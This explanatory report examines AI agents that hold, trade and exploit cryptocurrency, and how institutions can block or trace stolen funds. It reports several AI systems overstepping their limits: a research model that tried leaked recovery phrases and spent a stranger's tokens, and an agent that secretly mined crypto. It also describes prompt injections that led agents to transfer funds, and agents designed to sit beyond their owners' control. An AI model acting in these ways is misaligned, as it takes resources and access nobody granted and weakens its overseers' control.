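A simulated agent has no competitors, but in a real attack a bot might copy the agent's transaction, as happened to the Makina attacker, or the agent might have to pay most of its revenue to a block builder. Xiao and colleagues' test also omits monitoring firms that could raise an alarm and staff who could pause a contract during a longer attack.

Allowing repeated attempts is fairly realistic, because a real attacker can also practice on a private copy of the blockchain and send only the version that works. Each extra attempt adds to the model fees but doesn't alert anyone.

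The tests include part of the cost of cashing out. SCONE-bench counts only ETH or BNB, so the agent must sell what it steals at the prices in the simulated pools. In one A1 case, the agent found no pool where it could sell the stolen tokens and had to redeem them with their issuer for 2.36 ETH. These totals are more realistic than loss estimates that value every stolen token at its market price. But the simulation ends once the agent has ETH or BNB, before it tries to convert them into ordinary money or spend them.

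### Defenders with the same models

Most of the developers whose contracts were used in these tests didn't have such agents. Developers can now pay for a scan before releasing a contract, and security firms can use agents to check their findings. In *PoCo*, for example, Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn auditors' written descriptions of flaws into working demonstrations. If developers routinely fix what a cheap scan finds, attackers will find fewer flaws in new contracts than the results for 2020 to 2025 suggest.

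Older contracts are harder to protect because many have code that nobody can change. Only 153 of the 541 attacks in CyberChainBench involved a contract designed to let its developers replace the code.

The agents were also worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues replayed the original attack and past legitimate transactions against each repair:

| Model | Repairs that stopped the attack | Repairs that also kept legitimate transactions working |
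|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs almost always stopped the thief but almost always blocked honest users too. A developer would still have to test such a repair before using it.

A defender who finds a flaw in someone else's contract also has to reach a person who can act on it. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of one of the two vulnerable contracts but got no reply, and they couldn't find anyone to contact about the other.

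## Software agents that already hold and trade crypto assets

Software already holds and spends real crypto assets outside the laboratory. Its owners often call it autonomous, but its independence depends on who chooses its transactions and who can sign them.

Unlike an ordinary arbitrage bot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a language-model agent picks its own transactions. Its owner usually has a copy of the private key and can move the money at any time, but some developers put the key inside secure hardware so that no person can read it.

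| Software | Who chooses the transactions | Who can sign them | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trading bot | The programmer, in advance | The bot and its owner | The owner |
| Language-model agent with an ordinary wallet | The model, within its instructions | The agent and its owner | The owner |
| Language-model agent with a key in secure hardware | The model, within its instructions | Only the program in the hardware | Whoever hosts the machine or supplies the model |

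In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to act on its own judgement from its ability to resist interference and shutdown. They argue that a crypto wallet adds neither. A wallet lets software pay without waiting for a person's approval, which they call automation, but software can also do this through a bank's systems.

An owner can also give an agent less than full control of an account. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) distinguishes agents that only read blockchain data, agents that draft transactions, agents that act under delegated authority and agents that sign for themselves. An owner who has given an agent the private key can't take it back and can only move the money to a new account. A smart contract wallet is safer, since it can cap the agent's spending at, say, $100 a day and let the owner cancel the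 agent's permission.

Agents that pursue a financial goal over many steps were still "largely experimental" in 2025, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains by Romandini and colleagues. (It is a different paper from the survey of DeFi attacks with the same short title.)

### Keys that no person can read

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside it. A developer can use one to give an agent sole control of an account:

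1. The developer loads the agent's program into the sealed area.
2. The program generates a private key there and never reveals it.
3. The hardware signs a certificate with a fingerprint of the program, called an attestation.
4. Anyone who has the program's code can check that its fingerprint matches the certificate.

The certificate is of little use to someone who hasn't seen the code. Allen and colleagues point out that it proves a particular program is running, but not that the program is safe. Users also have to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the hardware's secret key and that nobody has found a way to break the seal. If the developer can install updates, a new version of the program could hand over the agent's key.

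Sealing the key also doesn't stop anyone from misleading the agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions AIXBT, an agent that sent about $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had injected a command. Secure hardware would have signed that transfer too if the command had reached the program running inside it.

Whoever hosts the machine can still unplug it. They can't take the money, but the agent can't spend it either, and if the machine held the only copy of the key, the money is lost. A developer can reduce this risk by spreading the agent over many machines so that no single host can shut it down, though someone has to pay for the machines. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network with secure hardware, that lets developers do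 this.

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that pays for its own existence and copies itself without human help. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that the models behind such agents run on the servers of centralized companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*. Such a company can cut off the agent regardless of what happens to the agent's key. An agent could instead use a model with published weights, but it would have to rent a computer powerful enough to run it.

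How long an agent can pay its own way depends on its savings K, its monthly costs c and its monthly income r. If costs exceed income,

months remaining = K / (c − r)

An agent with $1,000 and costs of $100 a month lasts 10 months without income. If it earned as much as the lowest-ranked arbitrage contracts did in 2023, which was less than $11 a month, it would last about 11 months.

### How Truth Terminal came by its money

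Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built it from a Llama model and trained it partly on conversations between two copies of Claude. It had a few dozen followers at first, according to Helm, a reporter for The Information. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it in public in the summer of 2024.

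The bot asked Andreessen for its own processor, plus $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. On July 9, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. He later called the money an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, DL News reports.

MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* (2026) says that the bot gave Andreessen an invented bitcoin address, and that Ayrey, not the bot, created a real wallet and corrected the post before any money moved. Bitcoin sent to the invented address would have been lost.

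Much more money came from GOAT, a memecoin (a token whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets). According to Index.vn, an anonymous user created GOAT in October 2024, named it after a joke in the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. Ayrey has said neither he nor the bot created it. The bot began posting about the token after another user encouraged it to, and the price rose as people bought.

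The wallet's 1.93 million GOAT were soon worth more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki, when all GOAT were worth over $400 million. The bot held about 0.2% of the total, so its publicity had mostly enriched other holders.

The wallet also could not have raised the full $832,000 by selling its tokens. Suppose the main exchange pool held 10 million GOAT and $4.31 million, which gives a price of about 43 cents per token. Under the constant-product rule, selling all 1.93 million tokens would bring in about $697,000, 16% less than the quoted value. The shortfall could have been greater, since buyers who were following the bot might have sold too once they saw its wallet selling.

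Creators of other memecoins named tokens in the bot's honour. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* puts the wallet at about $37.5 million, and MDZ puts it at $66 million. These later, larger figures should be read with the same caution, because nobody has offered either sum for the tokens.

Reports disagree about who can spend the money in Truth Terminal's wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* describes the bot as semi-autonomous and Ayrey as having personal control. Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. All Global News says that withdrawals need approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. The arrangement may have changed, but in all these accounts people control the money. According to MDZ, the bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000.

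Truth Terminal is good evidence that a language model can attract money, but not that it can keep it. Its first $50,000 was a gift from one rich admirer, whose posts also brought the bot an audience, and few other agents could count on a similar gift or similar publicity.

### Selling shares in an AI fund

ai16z launched in October 2024 as an investment fund run by AI, with money raised from token buyers. It later took the name of its software, ElizaOS. By January 2, 2025, its token had reached $2.47, which valued all the tokens at more than $2.6 billion.

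Allen and colleagues put the fund's peak assets at $22.9 million, less than 1% of the tokens' peak value. When one investor sells a token to another, the price can rise without any money reaching the fund.

In April 2026 Burwick Law filed a class action alleging that the founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled the fund they had advertised as autonomous. The suit also alleged that a change of token had increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, with 40% going to insiders. Cryptoast's *ElizaOS* reports that Walters called the claim ridiculous but paid all the money the project had left to settle it, because he couldn't afford to fight it. In August he declared the token dead.

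A settlement doesn't prove the allegations. But the investors recovered something only because they could identify people and a company to sue, which they could not have done with an anonymous agent.

### Two weeks of live trading

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange. The models made leveraged bets on the prices of major crypto assets without a person approving each trade. When the first season of this contest, Alpha Arena, ended in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four had lost between about 30% and more than 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost the most.

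Two and a half weeks is too short to tell skill from luck. If six traders each have an even chance of making money, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 98%

Leverage also magnifies both lucky and unlucky results. A useful trial would run each model many times, through both rising and falling markets. All six models are now old, so their losses are weak evidence of what current models would do.

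Even the winner gained only about $2,200, trading with $10,000 from Nof1. A flash loan could not have replaced that money, because the bets stayed open for minutes or days.

### What an agent can buy

An agent that has stablecoins can spend some of them without opening a bank account. One way is x402, a payment standard developed by the exchange company Coinbase. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a message that the designers of the web reserved for websites that charge for access. A purchase goes like this:

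1. The agent requests a web page, some data or another online service.
2. The website replies with the 402 message, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The website checks the payment and delivers the service.

Allen and colleagues explain that earlier attempts at tiny web payments failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make that decision quickly under a policy its owner has set. At one cent per request, an agent that borrowed $16 against $20 of ether could pay for 1,600 requests.

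An agent paying through x402 has to trust the seller, though the seller doesn't need to know who the agent is. The payment isn't atomic in the way a flash loan is, because the blockchain can't check whether a website delivered what it promised. A website could take a one-cent payment and return nothing. The agent would lose very little, but it would risk much more if it were paying $1,000 for a month of computing.

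x402 has competitors that rely less on crypto. Google and a group of payment companies have introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, which can use stablecoins among other methods, and Visa and Mastercard are building ways for agents to shop on a customer's behalf. With a card, though, the customer has already passed a bank's identity check. Stablecoins matter more to an agent with no such customer behind it.

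That agent can buy only from sellers who accept its money and don't check its identity. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models could often complete individual steps of copying themselves to outside servers, such as starting rented machines, but not the whole process. Identity verification was a particular obstacle, and money alone would not have overcome it. The issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze them.

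### Money that nobody gave them

Two trade-press reports from October 2026 describe an AI system that spent someone else's tokens. OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had used a stranger's wallet to finish putting a smart contract on a blockchain, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026). The model had run out of its own tokens. It then tried 362 recovery phrases, lists of words that restore access to a wallet, that people had left public online. According to *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026), one of them opened a wallet that held tokens, and the model spent them.

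The tokens were on Sepolia, a test network for developers, and were not meant to have monetary value, so the model gained no real capital. It did take someone else's tokens to finish its task, and the same steps would work on a wallet with real money. But a wallet with real money and a published phrase would probably be empty already, because anyone who finds the phrase can take the money.

Marino and Juels also mention an agent under development at Alibaba. Researchers there found that it had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins in exchange for computing work. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and it used Alibaba's computing power. Marino and Juels don't say whether the mining earned anything.

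Neither case is a verified example of an AI system obtaining spendable crypto capital without permission. The bot that copied the Makina attack captured real money, but it was built to copy profitable trades, and nothing published shows that a language model was involved.

Blockchain records don't show which borrowers are AI agents, so it is hard to find out how often agents use flash loans or DeFi lending. To measure this, researchers would need a list of addresses that developers had confirmed as belonging to agents, and the list would omit any agents whose developers chose not to disclose them.

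### Where the starting capital came from

| Case | Source of the first money | What happened next | Who had control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A donor's bitcoin, then donated tokens | Token buyers raised the price | Ayrey, possibly with a council |
| ai16z | Token buyers | The token collapsed | Walters and insiders, according to the lawsuit |
| Alpha Arena | The organizer | Two models gained and four lost | Nof1 |
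| GPT-5.6 Sol | Test tokens for its task | It took a stranger's test tokens | OpenAI |
| Alibaba's agent | The developer's computing power | It tried to mine coins | Alibaba |

None of these agents built its capital from nothing by trading. Flash loans make that possible in principle, but agents have so far gained far more from attention than from trading skill.

An agent can borrow against its assets, but some make better collateral than others. Truth Terminal's first gift could have been exchanged for a token that tracks bitcoin, which many lending protocols accept. At a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 70%, $50,000 in that token would secure a loan of up to $35,000. A memecoin is much worse collateral because a lender may be unable to sell it when its price falls. The $37.5 million in the wallet might therefore secure only a small loan, or none.

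### Does crypto create new routes to harm?

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates kinds of danger that access to ordinary money does not. In their running example, an agent told to increase its crypto holdings launches a pyramid scheme to do so. They base the argument on four properties of blockchains.

Marino and Juels call one of these sovereignty, meaning that no bank or government stands between an account and its money. The agent in their example could keep collecting from its victims because nobody could close its account. This holds when only the agent can use the account's key. In the cases above, though, people could still reach the money or the agent. Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet, OpenAI ran its own model, and a lawsuit emptied ai16z's treasury. Access to a blockchain didn't put these agents beyond their owners'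 control, so the cases don't yet test the danger that Marino and Juels have in mind.

The evidence for immutability is stronger. A blockchain has no procedure for cancelling a completed payment, so an agent's mistake is permanent unless the recipient agrees to return the money. Besides the AIXBT theft, Marino and Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank might have stopped or reversed such a payment. Smart contracts can also be permanent, so the pyramid scheme might keep taking money after its creator had shut down. Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions, including contracts with built-in ways to stop them.

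Pseudonymity is the hardest property to test. Blockchain addresses carry no names, so an agent could hide both its owner's identity and the fact that it is an agent. Almost every agent discussed here is known because its developers publicized it or reported what it had done. Agents that hid successfully would be missing here, even if they were common. The person who created GOAT did stay anonymous, which shows that pseudonymity can protect people.

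The remaining property is trustless exchange. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. Marino and Juels worry that an agent could use such a contract to hire criminals, who normally have good reason to distrust an anonymous client.

Such a contract would need a way to verify that the crime happened. Allen and colleagues describe one in which the criminal secretly registers a detail of the crime beforehand, and a language model later checks news reports for it. The model's operator could refuse to answer, and a false news report could trigger the payment. None of the agents above has done anything similar. The closest real example is a lawful one, in which a website sells data through x402 to a customer it can't identify.

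An agent with access to crypto still needs someone to give it money, something to sell or a way to steal. GPT-5.6 Sol had a working wallet when it ran out of tokens. The cases don't support Marino and Juels's claim that access to crypto is "virtually synonymous" with the ability to gain resources.

Critics could also reply that fraud, theft and hired crime on blockchains are old problems, whoever is responsible. Marino and Juels answer that AI agents add something new because they can operate in large numbers, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that their owners never intended. There is some evidence for the last two. Lobstar Wilde made an expensive mistake, and GPT-5.6 Sol took tokens because it needed them for another task. The claim about large numbers is still a prediction, since each of these cases involved a single agent or project.

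## What people and institutions can still block

Suppose an agent earns $10,000 in stablecoins with flash loans and wants to rent servers from a company that accepts only bank transfers. The money has to pass through a lending contract, a block, a token's contract, perhaps a bridge to another network, and an exchange that pays out dollars. People can intervene at each point, but most can act only after the loan.

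| Who can intervene | When | Speed | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol administrators | Before the next loan | Minutes, once someone notices | Finished loans, and contracts with no pause |
| Block builders and node providers | Before the transaction | Immediate for listed addresses | Anything another builder accepts |
| A small network's validators | After | About two hours in one case | Money that has left the network |
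| Stablecoin issuers | After | Usually hours | Ether, bitcoin, Dai |
| Bridge operators | When money changes networks | Minutes to hours | Money that stays put or uses another bridge |
| Exchanges | Before paying out national currency | As long as the check takes | Money spent without an exchange |

### Pausing a lender or refusing a transaction

Aave's administrators can pause lending in an asset, while Morpho's governance has no power to halt a market. A pause stops new loans but doesn't undo earlier ones. In April 2026 the rsETH thief sent a second forged message, for another 40,000 tokens. Kelp's emergency signers blocked it, according to Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO*. This saved about $100 million, valuing the tokens at the same price as those already stolen. A flash loan attack needs only one transaction, so a pause helps only if staff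 spot the preparations.

Block builders can leave a transaction out, but it then waits for a builder who will accept it. If a fraction q of blocks exclude an address, and each block is independent of the last, the average wait on Ethereum is

wait = 12 seconds / (1 − q)

If only Titan, which produces half of Ethereum's blocks, excluded an address's transactions, they would wait 24 seconds on average. If 80% of blocks excluded them, the average wait would be a minute. The United States sanctioned the privacy service Tornado Cash in August 2022, and by that November, services that left out its transactions were handling nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks. The transactions still got through. A minute's delay would make an arbitrage bot miss its trade but would hardly affect a thief moving ether.

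Node providers, companies that connect users to the network, also refused requests involving Tornado Cash. Aave's website blocked some people only because a prankster had sent them small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash. But an agent can bypass both the website and the node providers by running its own node and calling the lending contract directly.

### When validators rewrite the ledger

On August 30, 2026, someone drove up the price of TONIC, a thinly traded token, and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending protocol on the Cronos network. Cronos's team noticed 36 minutes after the borrowing. The validators halted the network and restored it to the last block before the attack, which cancelled $111.2 million of the borrowing. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the attacker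 had already moved the other $9.19 million to other networks.

The restoration erased an hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. Someone who had sold a token on Cronos and been paid on another network could have ended up with both the token and the payment. Cronos was still settling such discrepancies with exchanges and bridges a week later.

Cronos could halt and rewind its blockchain because it has only 33 validators, all invited, as Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* points out. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands, and its users have agreed to reverse a theft only once, in 2016, when most of them adopted software that returned ether stolen from a fund called The DAO. The rest kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

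### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

The contracts for USDT and USDC each contain a blacklist. Once the issuer (Tether for USDT, Circle for USDC) adds an address, the contract blocks transfers of that address's tokens. Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens whenever it considers that prudent, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, and Dai's contract has no blacklist.

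The largest documented freeze followed the Binance theft of October 29, 2026. About $2.67 billion of the $6.36 billion taken was frozen, according to the analytics firm TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. Tether froze about $1.57 billion, Circle froze more than $800 million, and the smaller issuers Ripple and World Liberty Financial froze most of the rest of that $2.67 billion. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, also used its emergency powers to freeze 8,426 ether (ETH) there.

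The thief tried to get ahead of the freezes by selling USDT to trading firms and borrowing ether against USDT on Aave. Suppose the thief deposits $100 million in USDT, borrows $75 million in ether, and never repays the loan. The thief gives up $25 million but keeps ether that Tether can't freeze, even if it blacklists the thief's address. Tether also can't freeze the deposited USDT in Aave's pool without locking up every other depositor's USDT. Aave values the deposit at the oracle price, so the thief avoids the slippage of a huge sale.

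An overcollateralized loan can therefore turn money that an issuer can freeze into money that it can't. After the sales and loans, the thief held more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 bitcoin. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) values what the thief still controlled at about $2.4 billion.

Freezing money doesn't return it to its owners. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that legal experts questioned who had the right to claim the frozen tokens and how authorities would handle competing claims from customers and others. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the frozen wallets didn't belong to the hackers.

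### No issuer freezes in 60 attacks

The security firm Blockaid studied 60 major attacks from January to August 2026, with combined losses of $1.18 billion. It found no case in which an issuer's blacklist had frozen or recovered any of the money, according to EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026).

By September 2, victims had recovered $9.8 million and another $81.4 million was frozen, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). Protocols, governance bodies and validators had secured $90.4 million of that $91.2 million. All of it came from five attacks.

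Blacklists were technically available in only 16 of the 60 attacks, according to EconoTimes. (Radar Digital also reports 16, but as the number of attacks whose proceeds sat at known addresses where nobody could freeze them.) Zero successes in 16 attacks is weaker evidence against blacklists than zero in 60. If issuers could stop the money 17% of the time, they would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all 16 attacks.

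Blockaid's total for all frozen and returned money leaves out some successes. It is less than the $111.2 million of borrowing that the Cronos validators cancelled in August, so Blockaid must have excluded that case or not counted the reversal as a recovery. The total also excludes prevented thefts, such as Kelp's blocked withdrawal.

| Case or sample | Amount taken | Frozen, returned or reversed |
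|---|---|---|
| 255 thefts in 2025 | $4.04 billion | 9.5% frozen, 6.5% returned |
| Blockaid's 60 attacks, January–August 2026 | $1.18 billion | 7.7%, none by issuers |
| Tectonic, August 2026 | $120.4 million | 92%, by validators |
| Bitget, September 2026 | $387.5 million | 0.08%, by issuers |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | About 42%, nearly all by issuers |

The total for 2025 comes from Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026), and the percentages for that year from BeInCrypto. The figures for the theft from Bitget, another exchange, come from White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*.

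Issuers did much better with Binance than with Bitget, probably because of what the thieves held and how long they held it. The Bitget thieves swapped nearly everything into assets that nobody could freeze. In Blockaid's sample, thieves typically first moved the money after 17 minutes, and stolen stablecoins typically reached a decentralized exchange after 18. The Binance thief had billions of dollars in stablecoins, far too much to sell that quickly, and the whole industry was watching.

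By contrast, an agent with a small profit, such as $10,000 of USDC, can swap it for ether in seconds. If it makes the swap the last step of the flash loan transaction, the issuer never has anything to freeze. Issuers can stop some thieves, but they are least likely to stop thefts that fit in one transaction.

Negotiation may work better. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports Blockaid's finding that teams sometimes froze money lost through code flaws or negotiated its return, while money stolen with private keys usually disappeared.

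### Getting to a bank account

An exchange such as Coinbase identifies its customers before it pays out dollars. In the European Union, it must also verify that a customer owns an outside wallet when a transfer to or from it exceeds 1,000 euros. An agent can't pass these checks, but its owner can open an account and withdraw the agent's lawful profits. An agent that has no owner, or is hiding from its owner, would need someone else to open an account in their own name.

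These checks seem to have made thieves more cautious. BeInCrypto reports that they sent much less money directly to exchanges in the second half of 2025, and that nearly half of what they stole was still unspent when Global Ledger analyzed the thefts. Some thieves may be waiting by choice rather than because of the checks.

An exchange can't refuse stolen money if it doesn't know about the theft. In a separate study, Global Ledger examined 34 attacks on bridges and similar protocols between 2021 and 2025. It found that thieves first moved the money after two and a quarter hours on average, while the public learned of the theft after about 22 hours. Victims recovered about 1.5% of the money.

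Marino and Juels list ways around controls on cashing out crypto, including exchanges that barely check identity, stablecoins with lax rules, and mixers, which hide where money came from. An agent can also buy some services directly with stablecoins, without using an exchange.

Tracing can also mislead investigators. Bloomberg Government's *To Address Crypto Fraud Effectively, Learn How Blockchain Works* notes that tracing follows money, not the people who own the accounts, so it can implicate someone who innocently received stolen money. Once money enters a mixer, it may be impossible to tell whose money comes out.

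### Sanctions on a program that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a mixer. Many people deposit the same amount, say 0.1 ETH, into a smart contract. Later each person withdraws 0.1 ETH to a new address, using a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits. The proof doesn't show which one, so an observer can only guess among the contract's earlier deposits.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through the service. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use it. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law let the government block foreigners' property, but the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted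 the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors have had more success against the people who wrote the code. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmission business, but it couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. SlowMist's *2025 Blockchain Security and AML Annual Report* describes a wider shift away from blanket sanctions on privacy tools and toward separating the technology from its criminal uses.

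Tornado Cash's contracts still work. Before the Binance theft, the attackers' new wallet received three withdrawals of 0.1 ETH from Tornado Cash, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026). The withdrawals gave the attackers untraceable ETH to pay for gas, the only thing a flash borrower must have in advance.

### When using a flaw is a crime

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, using much the same method as the later Tectonic attacker. He traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's token, borrowed against his inflated position and withdrew the loans. He didn't need a flash loan, because he had millions of dollars of his own. He then publicly called the scheme a profitable and legal trading strategy and returned about $67 million after a vote by Mango's token holders.

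A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge threw out all three convictions. He found that prosecutors had brought the commodities fraud and manipulation charges in the wrong place, since Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and not New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. The platform had no rule against manipulation, didn't require borrowers to promise repayment, and let anyone withdraw up to the limit its code calculated.

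A bank's application form gives it protection that collateral doesn't, because a borrower who lies on the form commits fraud. When a contract requires no statements from the borrower, a lie is harder to identify. The ruling doesn't legalize price manipulation, which is a separate offence, and it doesn't bind other courts.

The case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno raised a similar question. In April 2023 the brothers, who ran Ethereum validators, placed trades as bait for sandwich bots. When the bots responded, the brothers sent a false signature to the relay, the service that passes sealed blocks from builders to validators. The relay revealed the bots' trades early, and the brothers rearranged them to take about $25 million. Prosecutors called the signature a lie told to steal money, while the defence called the trade a successful strategy against bots that themselves profited from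 other users. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

Neither case shows that code exploits are beyond the criminal law. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, used flash loans in two 2022 attacks to take about $9 million from the exchange Crema Finance and $3.6 million from Nirvana Finance. At Crema, he fed the exchange's contract false price data, which is closer to ordinary deception than anything the judge found in Eisenberg's case. Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud and received a three-year sentence in 2024, so his case did not test the limits of the law.

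### Who answers for a trade that software placed

A court can't punish an AI agent or collect damages from it, so the court would look for a person or company to hold responsible. A Singapore case shows one approach. In 2017, after a fault at the exchange Quoine, the firm B2C2's trading software sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake that B2C2 couldn't fairly take advantage of.

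The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the software always responded the same way to the same conditions, the majority asked what its programmer had known or believed when he wrote it. He had set the extreme price as a precaution, not to exploit a mistake.

The test suits a fixed arbitrage bot. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can choose a trade that nobody wrote into it. The nearest equivalent would be to ask what the operator knew when they gave the agent its instructions and money, and whether they let it continue after seeing what it did. The answer would depend on the facts:

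- If the operator told the agent to exploit a contract, the agent is a tool, and the operator is as responsible as someone who wrote the attack by hand.
- If the operator told it only to make money and it manipulated a price, a fraud charge would be difficult, since fraud requires intent. Victims could still sue for carelessness or demand the profit back, because someone who receives stolen money innocently often has no right to keep it.
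- If an outsider tricked the agent, the outsider is the wrongdoer. In May 2026 hackers used hidden instructions to make an agent run by the company Bankr approve a transfer of about $216,000, according to CryptoPotato's report on the first half of the year.

The company that supplied the model is less directly involved in the trade. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product but don't cover purely financial losses. Contract terms usually limit claims for those losses too. If the company also ran the agent, as OpenAI did when its model spent a stranger's test tokens, it is responsible as the operator.

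Regulators and victims might also sue the lender. In 2021 the founders of bZx, expecting regulators to eventually ask it to comply with their rules, handed control to a group of token holders later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business. In 2023 a court ruled that the DAO was an association that could be sued and fined it $643,542. The DAO had not defended itself, so the court ruled without a full argument. In a separate case over a 2021 theft from bZx, a judge let victims argue that holders of its voting tokens were partners, each of whom could owe the whole loss.

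All of these routes require someone a court can identify, so an anonymous operator may escape them.

### Rules for a lender with no staff

Regulators have mostly written rules for companies and tried to find a company, or someone acting like one, behind each protocol. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, said in 2021 that DeFi software is not itself a regulated business, but that people who keep control or "sufficient influence" over it may count as one, even if they call it decentralized. The International Organization of Securities Commissions gave its members similar advice in 2023. Under this approach, the people who manage Aave's settings could be regulated, but there might be nobody to regulate if a protocol runs on a contract that no one can change.

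MiCA, the EU's main crypto law, excludes services that operate in a fully decentralized way without an intermediary, and it does not regulate crypto lending. MiCA doesn't define "fully decentralized", so a protocol with administrators can't be sure it qualifies. EU law is stricter on exchanges, where people convert crypto to cash. From July 2027, exchanges may not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide their transaction history.

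In the United States, financial institutions such as banks must identify their customers, but publishing software does not by itself make someone a financial institution. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, a requirement that takes effect by January 18, 2027. The version of the CLARITY Act that the House passed the same month exempted people who only write DeFi software or run nodes from much financial regulation, but not from laws against fraud and manipulation.

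These laws make it more likely that an agent will face a check when it tries to move funds out of DeFi, but none of them requires an immutable lending contract to identify borrowers.

### Should the lender check too?

A lending protocol could check identity. In 2022 Aave opened Aave Arc, a version in which only approved institutions could lend and borrow. The contract kept a list of approved addresses and rejected all others. If every lender did this, an anonymous agent couldn't borrow, and victims of an attack would know whom to sue. Because the check would come before the loan, it could also prevent losses.

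Requiring identity checks would greatly burden honest users. Someone with no passport or bank account can borrow from Aave today on the same terms as anyone else, and a business can borrow without revealing its finances to a company that might leak them. The typical flash loan funds a trade of about $100 or less, and almost any identity check would cost more than the profit.

Restricting a lending protocol to approved users could make lending less safe. Protocols rely on strangers to liquidate bad loans within minutes, often with flash loans. If only approved firms could do this, fewer would compete for each liquidation, and a sudden fall in prices would be more likely to leave bad debt. The protocol would also need someone to keep the list of approved users. That person's private key would be a target for thieves, and a government could order them to exclude its critics.

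Agents could also get around an identity check. Many lenders' code is public, so anyone could launch a copy without the check, although the copy would need to attract deposits. An agent's owner could also pass the check and then let the agent trade. The check would make it easier to find the owner afterward but would not show what the agent was about to do.

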